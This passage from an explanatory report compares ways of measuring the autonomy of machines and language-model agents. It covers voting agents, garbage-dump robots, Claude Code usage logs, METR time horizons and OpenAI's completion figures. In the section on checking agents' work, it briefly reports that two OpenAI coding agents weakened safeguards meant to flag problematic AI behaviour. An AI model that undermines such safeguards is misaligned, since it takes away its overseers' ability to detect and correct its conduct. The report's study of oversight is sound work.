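The agents had an unusual advantage, though, because they could look up how well every arrangement had performed in every situation. Such a complete record may not be necessary, since Martin and Barber report similar results with a simple set of rules. Each situation also lasted far longer than the agents took to switch arrangements. If conditions changed every few steps, the agents might spend most of their time renegotiating.

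The experiments support the idea that control over decisions affects performance, but they are a weaker test of the measure itself. All the agents that shared a decision had equal influence, so the experiments tested only the values 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, and no unequal share like the pump agent's 60%. No people took part, although the definition treats human intervention the same as intervention by a program.

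### Separate sources of dependence and counts of messages

Brainov and Hexmoor proposed a relative measure of autonomy in 2001. As Luck and colleagues describe it, an agent can be autonomous to different degrees from its user, its environment and a group of other agents. The water company's pump agent would score high on autonomy from its user, because no engineer has intervened for a month, but much lower on autonomy from the group. With both scores, the company would know whether to examine the engineer's habits or the electricity agent's orders.

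Autonomy from the environment depends on how predictable the environment is. Barber and Martin leave the environment out, so their pump agent has the same share of the votes in a dry month as in a month of floods. Brainov and Hexmoor's approach can rate the agent as less autonomous when it can't predict how much water will arrive.

Alonso and colleagues looked for evidence in the software instead. According to Hrabia and colleagues, they divided autonomy into three attributes: self-control, functional independence and the ability to evolve. They measured these with figures taken from the program's code and from its behaviour while it ran, such as the number of variables that describe its internal state and how often that state is updated. One of their formulas for functional independence uses the messages an agent receives:

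independence = 1 − (messages it must act on / all messages received)

If the pump agent receives 200 messages in a day and has to act on 50 of them, its score is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75. Such counts are easy to automate, and nobody has to judge what counts as an important decision. But if the other agents start sending 200 more weather reports a day, the score rises to 1 − 50/400 = 0.875, even though the pump agent still obeys 50 orders.

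The formula also gives every order the same weight. "Open valve 3" counts as one message, and so does an instruction to obey the electricity agent for the rest of the week. An agent that receives one message a day and has to act on it scores 0. If an agent receives no messages, it has no score, because the formula divides by zero. The score is probably most useful for following one agent over time, as long as the agents keep exchanging messages in the same way.

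### Two robots at a garbage dump

Hrabia and colleagues wanted to combine an agent's abilities with its dependence on others. They argue that complete autonomy can't exist because something outside a system has to supply its innermost motivation. Their framework first scores the capabilities that help a system adapt:

| Capability | How the assessor scores it |
|---|---|
| Perception and action | Diversity of the sensors and of the parts that act, such as arms and wheels |
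| Belief and reasoning | Amount of information processed, and how often the system updates its beliefs |
| Learning | Amount of past information used, and how often the system learns from it |
| Goals and planning | Share of the possible tasks for a goal that the system works out for itself |
| Decision-making | 1 if the system can make decisions, 0 if it cannot |

If a goal could involve eight elementary tasks and the system identifies six, its planning score is 6/8 = 0.75. A remote-controlled robot doesn't identify tasks itself because its operator gives it elementary ones, such as "turn right".

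The assessor rescales each measurement so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. She then adjusts it for the influence of others:

score = rescaled capability × weight × reliability × (1 − influence)

*Reliability* is how dependable another system is when it does part of the work. *Influence* is how much others restrict the use of the capability. The weights add up to 1, and the system's autonomy is the sum of all the scores, which ranges from 0 to 1.

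Hrabia and colleagues apply this to two imaginary robots that collect recyclable material from a garbage dump. Robot A has wheels, an arm, a gripper, an ordinary camera and a thermal camera. It sends its images to an online service that recognises objects with 80% accuracy, and every minute it learns from the last 100 objects. Robot B has wheels, two arms, two grippers, an ordinary camera and a smaller computer. It recognises objects by itself, but a person has to check 20% of its results. With equal weighting, Robot A scores higher overall.

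The adjustment for others gives two very different arrangements the same score. Suppose each robot has a rescaled score of 1 for recognition and the weight is 0.2. Robot A relies on a service that is wrong a fifth of the time, and it gets 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16. A person checks a fifth of robot B's work, and it gets 1 × 0.2 × 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16. The scores are equal even though the service's errors spoil the recycling and the person's checks should improve it. The accuracy of the service is itself a measure of performance, which weakens the possible defence that the framework of Hrabia and colleagues measures independence, not performance.

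Rescaling causes another problem when there are only two candidates. The framework measures diversity with the *Shannon index*, a formula from information theory:

diversity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here each p is the share of parts that belong to one type. If the types are wheels, arms and grippers, and each robot's wheels count as one part, A has one part of each type and a diversity of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. B has two arms and two grippers, so its diversity is about 1.05. The extra arm and gripper lower B's score because they make the mixture less even. Rescaling then turns this small difference into the largest possible one, giving A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.

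By the same method, A should also score higher on perception, because it has two kinds of camera and B has one. But Hrabia and colleagues name perception as the one capability on which A scores lower than B. They may have grouped the sensors differently, or the sentence may be a mistake. Either way, the result depends on what an assessor counts as a type.

An assessor can limit the stretching by choosing a wider range in advance. Hrabia and colleagues do this for computing power, which they grade from extra small to large. They also advise comparing individual capabilities rather than relying on the total. Their radar graph of the two robots has a common problem, which is that its area depends on the order of the axes.

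### When cooperation lowers the score

Suppose three drones that each flew alone start planning their routes together, with equal votes. By Barber and Martin's measure, each drone's autonomy over its own route falls from 1 to 1/3. On Clough's scale, the same change could raise each drone's level. The hydroelectric plant's coordination score would also go up.

Both results can be right because Barber and Martin measure how much control one member has, while the upper part of Clough's scale concerns what drones can do together. Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve certain goals under certain uncertainties without intervention by people or other systems outside it. His examples include a team that works without the general manager's help. Orders from the team's own manager do not count as outside intervention, because the manager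 is part of the team.

The autonomy score depends on where the assessor draws the system's boundary. If three drones have three votes each and a human commander has one, each drone controls 30% of the decisions, while the drones as a group control 90%. The commander would care mainly about the group's share, because it shows how much of the planning is left to her. An engineer who wants to know what happens when one drone loses its radio link needs to look at the drones individually.

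Hrabia and colleagues argue that a system loses no autonomy by handing work to a completely reliable partner, provided it can take the work back, but does lose autonomy if the partner is unreliable or has the right to restrict it. This avoids treating all cooperation as a loss of autonomy, though a partner that never makes mistakes may still be hard to replace if it shuts down.

A low individual score is a problem only if someone treats autonomy as the aim. *Coactive Design* (2010) argues that designers should start from how people and agents depend on one another in their joint work, and shape the abilities that make an agent autonomous around that. The three drones may avoid collisions because each has given up some control over its route.

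Cooperation has drawbacks. *Towards Collaborative Adaptive Autonomous Agents* describes a simulation in which groups of agents that were willing to help one another completed more tasks than selfish groups when few tasks depended on other tasks. As those dependencies increased, the agents dropped more tasks. They completed more when they could change how willing they were to cooperate. In the radar experiments, the best amount of shared control also changed with the situation.

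### Running programs and paper examples

Of these measures, Barber and Martin's has the strongest experimental support, because agents used its categories to control simulated radars. Alonso and colleagues designed their measures for real code, and some of them need a running program. The garbage robots existed only on paper, and Hrabia and colleagues left a full evaluation in robotics projects for later. Castelfranchi's account is a theory of dependence rather than a test. Luck and colleagues present Brainov and Hexmoor's dimensions as quantities that experimenters could measure and adjust.

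It is unclear whether work from 2025 and 2026 on teams of agents whose decisions come from large language models uses any of these measures. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes an approach for AI agents similar to that of Alonso and colleagues. It scores the *orchestration code*, the program that runs an agent, without having the agent perform tasks. This is cheaper and safer than a live test, but when the code lets one agent overrule another, it doesn't show how often that will happen.

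Barber and Martin's three sets could describe a team of programming agents without much change. If a lead agent divides a job among several others, it is the only member of D for the whole job, and the others belong to C. One of the others may have an autonomy of 0 for the whole job but 1 for its own part, if it alone decides how to do that part. If the team builds the wrong program, the user should check the lead agent's plan first. A fault confined to one part may come from the agent that wrote it.

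## Language-model agents and the share of work they do unaided

A language-model agent is a software agent in which a large language model makes the decisions and uses tools over many steps. Software engineers were the first to use such agents on a large scale. An engineer can ask one to fix a bug, and it will read the relevant files, edit them, run the tests and try again if they fail. How much of this it does unaided depends on the model's ability, how often the product makes it stop, and how much the user lets it do.

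Developers don't agree on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote definitions from OpenAI, which stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, and Anthropic, which stresses that a model directs its own process and use of tools. They treat autonomy as one of five qualities that make a system an agent, along with interaction with an environment, learning, pursuit of goals and consistency over time. They also cite research in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go. An autonomy level would help these people if they could use it to predict what the agent would do before it next consulted them.

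### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Examples, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for particular steps | Microsoft Copilot |
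| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, and can request changes | GitHub Copilot Agent |
| L4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs approval | Devin, SWE-agent |
| L5 | Observer | Watches a log and can switch the agent off | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

"Operator" here means a user who plans and drives the work, a narrower sense than it has for drones. The user can also be another agent, so a lead agent that assigns jobs might be the approver for the agents below it.

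Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent, keeping its model, tools and task the same throughout. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1, the agent suggests search terms while the user browses. At L3, it plans the research and asks the user which literature to explore further. At L4, it chooses a format for the report and asks only for confirmation, and at L5 it delivers a finished report. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability and environment.

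They also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to act on an intention. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes figures in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

The argument works better for limiting an agent's autonomy than for increasing it. Developers can always make a capable agent ask for permission, but stopping a weak agent from asking questions won't enable it to finish a hard job. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and their example of a less capable agent that works by itself involves simple, clearly defined tasks.

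A lower autonomy level isn't necessarily safer. Feng and colleagues imagine an L5 agent that can earn money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so only after its user approves. A safety test for fully independent earning would flag only the L5 agent, although the L4 agent needs just one click of approval to do the same thing.

### Certificates and a test for them

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue *autonomy certificates* that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government institute or a nonprofit such as METR, which tests AI models. A developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own tests. The certificate would need renewal if the developer later gave the agent a new tool or put it in a new environment.

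They suggest testing agents with an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts tasks alone, and if its success rate reaches a threshold T, it is at L5. Otherwise a user approves or rejects its actions, as at L4, then adds advice, as at L3, and so on until the agent reaches T. The least help it needs to reach T determines its level.

This test lets capability back in. Suppose T is 80% and the same agent attempts two sets of tasks, with these invented success rates:

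| Tasks | Alone | With approvals | With advice | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% | 90% | 95% | L5 |
| Hard | 40% | 55% | 82% | L3 |

The agent's design is the same in both rows, and its level differs only because the second set of tasks is harder. A stricter threshold of T = 90% would also change the level, putting the agent at L4 on the easy tasks. A certificate would therefore need to include the tasks and the threshold as well as the level.

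### Profiles and permission levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe an agent with a profile instead of a single level. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) summarises the profile as having four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks it can do). Like the NIST framework's three axes, the profile separates the difficulty of the work from the agent's independence. The calculator agent would score high on autonomy and low on the other three dimensions.

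Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use two ratings. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and wanted a procedure that engineers, lawyers and risk managers could all follow. In paraphrase, their levels are:

| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called, such as a label for an image | Carry out single tasks when a person calls it |
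| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Recommend actions, which people carry out |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person defines | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo its actions or other protection |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
| 5 | Monitor itself, adapt and run a whole operation | Make decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

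Reviewers rate capability first, and that rating caps the permission level. An agent at C3, for example, can receive A3 at most. The reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it is not. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

Zheng and colleagues apply this to two systems the company uses. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each of its agents is at C3, but together they can find a gap, work out its cause and start a repair, so the whole system is at C4. The company holds it at A3 because a repair without oversight could corrupt data that other systems need. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 but may only give advice (A2), because a mistake in equipment size is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

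Zheng and colleagues justify A3 for the data system partly by arguing that its repairs are reversible. But they warn that a bad repair can lower data quality without anyone noticing. People have to detect an error before they can reverse it, so A3 protects the company only if its checks catch such errors.

The cap on permission can be too strict for narrow agents. The calculator agent would probably be at C1, which limits it to A1, where it acts only when a person calls it. Yet it could safely run in the background all day, and Feng and colleagues use it as an example of high autonomy. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but in their table, that freedom still can't exceed the cap.

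Both examples come from the company that designed the scheme. They show that the company's staff can use the ratings, but not that two teams of reviewers would independently choose the same ones. Zheng and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much such judgments vary.

### One coding agent on three schemes

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gets quite different ratings on these schemes. By default, its user has to approve every action, but the user can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent at any time. Applying the published definitions gives roughly these results:

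| How the engineer uses it | User's role | Capability | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | L1 by its approvals, L3 by its planning | C4 | A3 |
| Approves automatically and can undo any change | L3 or L4 | C4 | A3 |
| Approves automatically, and changes go straight to customers | L3 or L4 | C4 | A4 |

The first row doesn't fit any one of Feng and colleagues' levels. They list approval before actions as a control for L1 agents, but an L1 user also plans the work, whereas Claude Code can do much of the planning itself.

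When the engineer switches to automatic approval, the agent moves up Feng and colleagues' scale because the user does less. Its permission level stays at A3, because that level covers both actions a person approves and actions a person can reverse. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that saves its changes to a repository, where engineers can restore the earlier version.

The disagreement is reversed in the third row, where the changes go straight to customers. The user is as involved as before, so the user's role doesn't change, but the permission level rises to A4 because a customer may see a mistake before anyone can undo it. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile, automatic approval would raise the agent's autonomy, while direct release to customers would probably raise its efficacy.

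Claude Code can't reach L5 under any of these settings, because its user can interrupt it and give new instructions, while an L5 agent's user has only an emergency off switch. Adding a way to redirect an L5 agent would therefore lower its level, even if nobody used it.

### Inspecting an agent's code

An assessor could try to answer some of these questions by reading the code that runs the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon and colleagues score this orchestration code on *impact*, which concerns what the agent can do and where, and *oversight*, which concerns how people can watch and control it. They demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on some applications made with it.

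Code inspection works well for finding permissions that the program enforces, such as a requirement for a person's approval before every command. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary test but object that it doesn't capture how users and agents interact. Claude Code, for example, offers manual and automatic approval as two settings of the same product. An assessor could learn from the code that automatic approval exists, but not how many people use it.

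### How long Claude Code runs

Researchers can answer that question from usage logs. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of two sets of logs. The first came from Claude Code, where its researchers could follow whole sessions. The second covered 998,481 *tool calls* (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. In the second set, the researchers could see each action and its context but could not link the actions into sessions.

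The researchers measured how long Claude Code works in a single turn, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

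Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. It takes this as a sign that users were building trust and attempting more ambitious work, and that existing models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. This explanation is plausible, but the smoothness is weak evidence for it, because a sudden improvement in the model could also produce a smooth increase. The plotted values are seven-day averages, and users may switch to a new model gradually.

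Run length can even fall when the user helps no more than before. This happens if a new model does the same job twice as fast, or if several agents split the job and work simultaneously. A slow agent would look more autonomous than a fast one, like the slower vehicle in the water company's tunnel.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Experienced users would therefore appear to give the agent more autonomy if a study counted only approvals, but less if it counted only interruptions.

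According to Anthropic, these users have shifted from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up.

Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells the product, so it has an interest in that conclusion. To support it properly, the researchers would need to compare how many harmful actions went unstopped under each kind of supervision. The rates of approval and interruption don't measure this.

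The logs do separate help that the agent requests from help that its user imposes, a distinction that is missing from most robotaxi figures. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude sorted the reasons in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

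| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request a password or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
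| To get approval for an action | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

At least 19% of the interruptions (the last three reasons combined) do not indicate that the agent had failed. The agent's reasons for stopping also bear on its level. Offering a choice of approaches fits a user acting as a consultant (L3), while requesting access or approval fits an approver (L4). An assessor with these logs could report how often an agent works in each way instead of assigning it a single level.

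Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these figures are more informative than run length because they cover both how much help the agent received and how well it did. But the users all work for the agent's maker, and Claude judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

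A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls by agents that other companies built. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Both are probably too high, because Claude also classified these calls, and when the researchers checked its classifications, they found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The percentages are based on individual actions, so an agent that edits 500 files for one customer counts 500 times as much as one that sends a single message.

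In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied logs from OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. They found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. These figures measure what users request, so a user who asks for a day's work and gets nothing usable counts the same as one who gets a finished program.

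Total time spent with an agent is harder to interpret. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, average use was 20 hours per week. People may have spent some of those hours watching an agent closely or repairing its mistakes.

### METR's time horizons

Tests can measure an agent's capability without the influence of a user's trust. METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. Skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes them. An agent then attempts the same tasks alone. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. The curve has the form

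chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 12 hours and b is 1. Its chance of success is then 80% on a three-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task.

These horizons are all measured in the hours a human would need. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in 40 minutes, so the horizon doesn't show how long the agent can run unattended. This also limits a comparison in Anthropic's study between Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours and a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests from these figures that people give models less freedom than they can handle, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. An agent that did five hours' worth of human work in 42 minutes would produce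 both figures while using all of its measured capability.

METR's 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years, a 3.3-fold increase each year. In January 2026, Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by March METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's latest update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the horizons of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase each year.

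The estimates for the best models are imprecise. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate. She explains that the task set had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long these would take a person instead of timing someone. The model could also do nearly all of the tasks, which left too few failures to locate its limit.

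The November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These should help separate the best models. But the times humans need to complete them are also estimates, and timing several experts on a task that takes weeks would be slow and expensive.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not reflect equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time people need goes from 2 minutes to 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

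### OpenAI's unaided completions

OpenAI has measured how often agents finish real work for its researchers without help. It published the latest figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
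|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The share doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

The share of tasks that agents completed unaided varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for *inference and serving*, which runs finished models and delivers their answers. These figures are shares of tasks, like the hydroelectric plant's score for operator independence, but they come from actual work instead of a list of functions.

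The 75% of complex inference coding tasks not counted in the 25% can include tasks that an agent completed after a researcher helped, so the summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, is misleading in stating that agents "fail 75%" of them. The actual failure rate could be much lower, because OpenAI had reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

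That earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company judged success at the time. An AI classifier examined the sessions, estimated how long each task would take a person and looked for evidence of the outcome. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If researchers quietly abandon bad results more often than good ones, failures were more likely to be left out, and the published success rate is too high. OpenAI updated its method for its comparison of March and October, so the September figures shouldn't be mixed with those in the table.

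### Which tasks people hand over

A completion share can rise even if the agents do not improve. Suppose researchers assign only two kinds of task, and agents always complete 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the serving tasks. The numbers of tasks are invented:

| Month | Monitoring tasks | Serving tasks | Completed unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 20 | 80 | 36% |
| October | 60 | 40 | 57% |

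The share rises by 21 percentage points only because researchers gave the agents more of the work they were already good at. If researchers instead respond to a better agent by giving it harder tasks, the share may stay the same or fall.

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so the increase doesn't measure a change in capability alone. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person helps, but it still puts a three-hour monitoring job in the same group as a three-hour coding job. To correct for changes in the mixture of tasks, OpenAI could apply each month's success rate for each kind of task to one fixed mixture. A city could use the same method to compare two robotaxi fleets that drive on different roads. OpenAI's present figures support the conclusion that agents were finishing a larger share of the work they received, but not that their ability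 had doubled.

Someone may also have to check the work that agents complete unaided. If a researcher assigns ten three-hour tasks and the agents complete 46% unaided, she can expect four or five to be fine, but she may have to examine all ten to find them. The time this takes affects how much work she saves, but the completion share doesn't include it. An agent could also do damage while completing a task. EconoTimes mentions a separate incident in which two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

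OpenAI's figures for total work give a rough idea of how closely people could have watched its agents. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If every researcher had spent the whole day watching one agent at a time, they could have covered only 1 / 3.1 ≈ 32% of the agents' running time. The researchers also had other work, so agents must have run most of the time without anyone's full attention, although one person can glance at several agents in turn.

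### Long horizons and shorter jobs

The latest time horizons seem hard to reconcile with OpenAI's completion shares. OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. With a time horizon of one working week, taken as 40 hours, and b at 1, METR's curve gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + 6/40) ≈ 87% on a six-hour task. With b at 0.5, which makes success decline much more gradually with task length, the rate would still be about 72%.

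Part of the gap comes from what each organisation counts. METR tests an agent alone, so every success is unaided. OpenAI's researchers can step in at any time, and a task no longer counts as unaided if they do, even if the agent would eventually have succeeded. The researchers may also use weaker models for some of their work, and a task that a classifier estimates would take a human six hours may get a different estimate from METR.

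The kind of work probably also matters. Most progress on METR's tasks has come on those with answers a computer can check, which makes them easier to use in training too. METR has now added tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

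Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar result when testing six leading models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. That standard is demanding, and a draft that falls short of it may still save someone several hours. But a manager who gave an agent such a task because the agent had a week-long time horizon would need to set aside time to correct the result.

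## What the cases share, and where a measure fails in another domain

A drone and a power plant have much less in common than METR's tasks and Epoch AI's everyday work, which both take place on a computer. The table compares the seven cases. The small drones have two rows because the Lowell team ranked them in two ways. For the robotaxis and the language-model agents, the table includes only one of several measures each.

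| Case | Quantity | Denominator | Judge | Does context count? | How scores combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clough's scale | Functions a drone has | None | Whoever reads the chart | No | No rule when columns disagree |
| NIST framework | Mission, environment, human independence | Mission time, for interventions | An assessor, who also picks the metrics | Yes, on two of the three axes | Weighted averages on each axis |
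| Small drones, by parts | A level and ten features | Often the group's best or total | The test team | No | Weighted sum or product, then a distance |
| Small drones, by test flights | Results in up to six tests | The tests each drone took | Fuzzy rules from the test team | Yes | Geometric mean |
| Robotaxis in California | Disengagements | Miles | The companies | No | One ratio |
| Hydroelectric plant | Tasks and faults the software handles, plus two ratings | Operators' old tasks; all alarms or failure types | The software's designers | Only through the plant's own lists | Product of two sums |
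| Agents that share decisions | Votes on a goal | All votes on that goal | The agents' designers | The goal does, the surroundings don't | Goals stay separate |
| OpenAI's agents | Tasks completed unaided | Tasks researchers handed over | An AI classifier | Partly, through task length and type | One percentage |

Most of these figures are percentages, but of different things. The software at the hydroelectric plant scored 100% for operator independence, based on two controls. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, based on the tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to hand over. The two figures therefore don't show that a set of if-then rules for turbines is more than twice as independent as an agent that writes software.

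The table's column of judges is also a reason for caution, because a company scoring its own product can count honestly and still choose the list that favors it. Of the table's scores for real products, only those for the small drones came from people who neither built nor ran the machines.

Several of the measures also follow a similar sequence of steps. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question*, a team at the Air Force Research Laboratory thought research on human performance was a good place to look for metrics because machines were replacing people. The team called the observe–orient–decide–act loop, a model of how fighter pilots make decisions, an obvious choice for the Air Force. Clough's columns roughly follow that sequence, as do the categories in the NIST group's hybrid method and the four functions behind the small drones' levels.

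The four-step loop suits almost any machine. For example, a turbine's agent reads the flow and temperature, compares them with past data, picks a blade tilt and sets it. A measure usually fails in a new domain because its description of good performance at each step no longer fits. Scoring each step separately at least shows where the failure is, but managers tend to want one number. NIST's early meeting notes mention a scheme with a scale for each step. Managers preferred to say "my vehicle is a 5", while developers resisted merging the scales.

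### A power plant on a drone scale

Placing the hydroelectric plant on Clough's scale shows why Foreman and colleagues complained that drone metrics "focus on mobility".

At level 1, a drone carries out a preplanned mission. The plant has no route and its work never ends, so it is hard to say what its mission would be. At levels 3 to 5, a drone copes with faults, as a turbine's agent does when it cools an overheating generator. From level 6, drones coordinate with one another, as the turbines' agents do when they share water.

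Clough's scale has no rule for entries that don't apply to the system being rated, so two assessors looking at the same if-then rules could rate the plant six levels apart. A literal assessor would stop at level 1 and put the plant at level 0, with the radio-controlled model aircraft. A more generous assessor would skip every entry about flight and put it at level 6, above NASA's storm-tracking drone.

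The assessor could rewrite the chart for power plants, replacing "fly the route" with "hold today's flow target". The new scale would be usable, but a level 4 plant would have nothing in particular in common with a level 4 drone. TRL, a British transport research organisation, made this kind of change for construction machines. Its *Connected Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework V1.1a* presents the levels, among other uses, as a shared language for comparing different manufacturers' machines. Its excavator example also shows a limit of such levels. An excavator does many kinds of work, so manufacturers are likely to automate it one function at a time. A single level for the whole machine would hide whether it can dig by itself, load a truck by itself or do both.

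The NIST framework is somewhat better suited to a machine that never moves. Its definition of an unmanned system includes stationary ones, and Huang and colleagues meant the framework to cover manufacturing and medical care as well as defence. But they acknowledge that their early work with the Army made the mission and environment metrics mostly military. Many of the environmental metrics, such as turning radius, soil type and obstacle density, have no sensible value for a turbine.

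The framework's general ratio of possible choices to correct ones does apply to a river turbine. If the blades have 20 possible settings and two of them give close to maximum power, the ratio is 20/2 = 10. But the assessor has to decide what counts as "close", and if she accepts four settings, the ratio for the same river falls to 5.

METR's time horizon fails at the plant for a different reason. It can only be measured on tasks that a person can finish, and keeping the river's level near 455 feet is ongoing work. An assessor could time an operator on one job, such as cooling a generator, but that would measure only a small part of what the software does.

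### A coding agent on the plant's axes

The four axes for the hydroelectric plant look more promising for a coding agent because they don't involve movement. But to score operator independence for an agent that works for a software engineer, an assessor needs a list of everything the engineer does.

Suppose someone lists ten jobs, including reading the code, writing a change and running the tests, and the agent does eight of them, for a score of 80%. Splitting "writing a change" into six smaller jobs, all of which the agent does, raises the score to 13/15 ≈ 87%. Keeping the original ten and adding ten that the agent doesn't do, such as talking to customers and deciding which features to drop, lowers the score to 8/20 = 40%.

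The assessor at the plant had a milder version of this problem, since they could list two jobs or five. But someone who watched a few shifts there could write down nearly every routine job. A similar list for a software engineer would never be complete, because the work changes with each project and each new tool.

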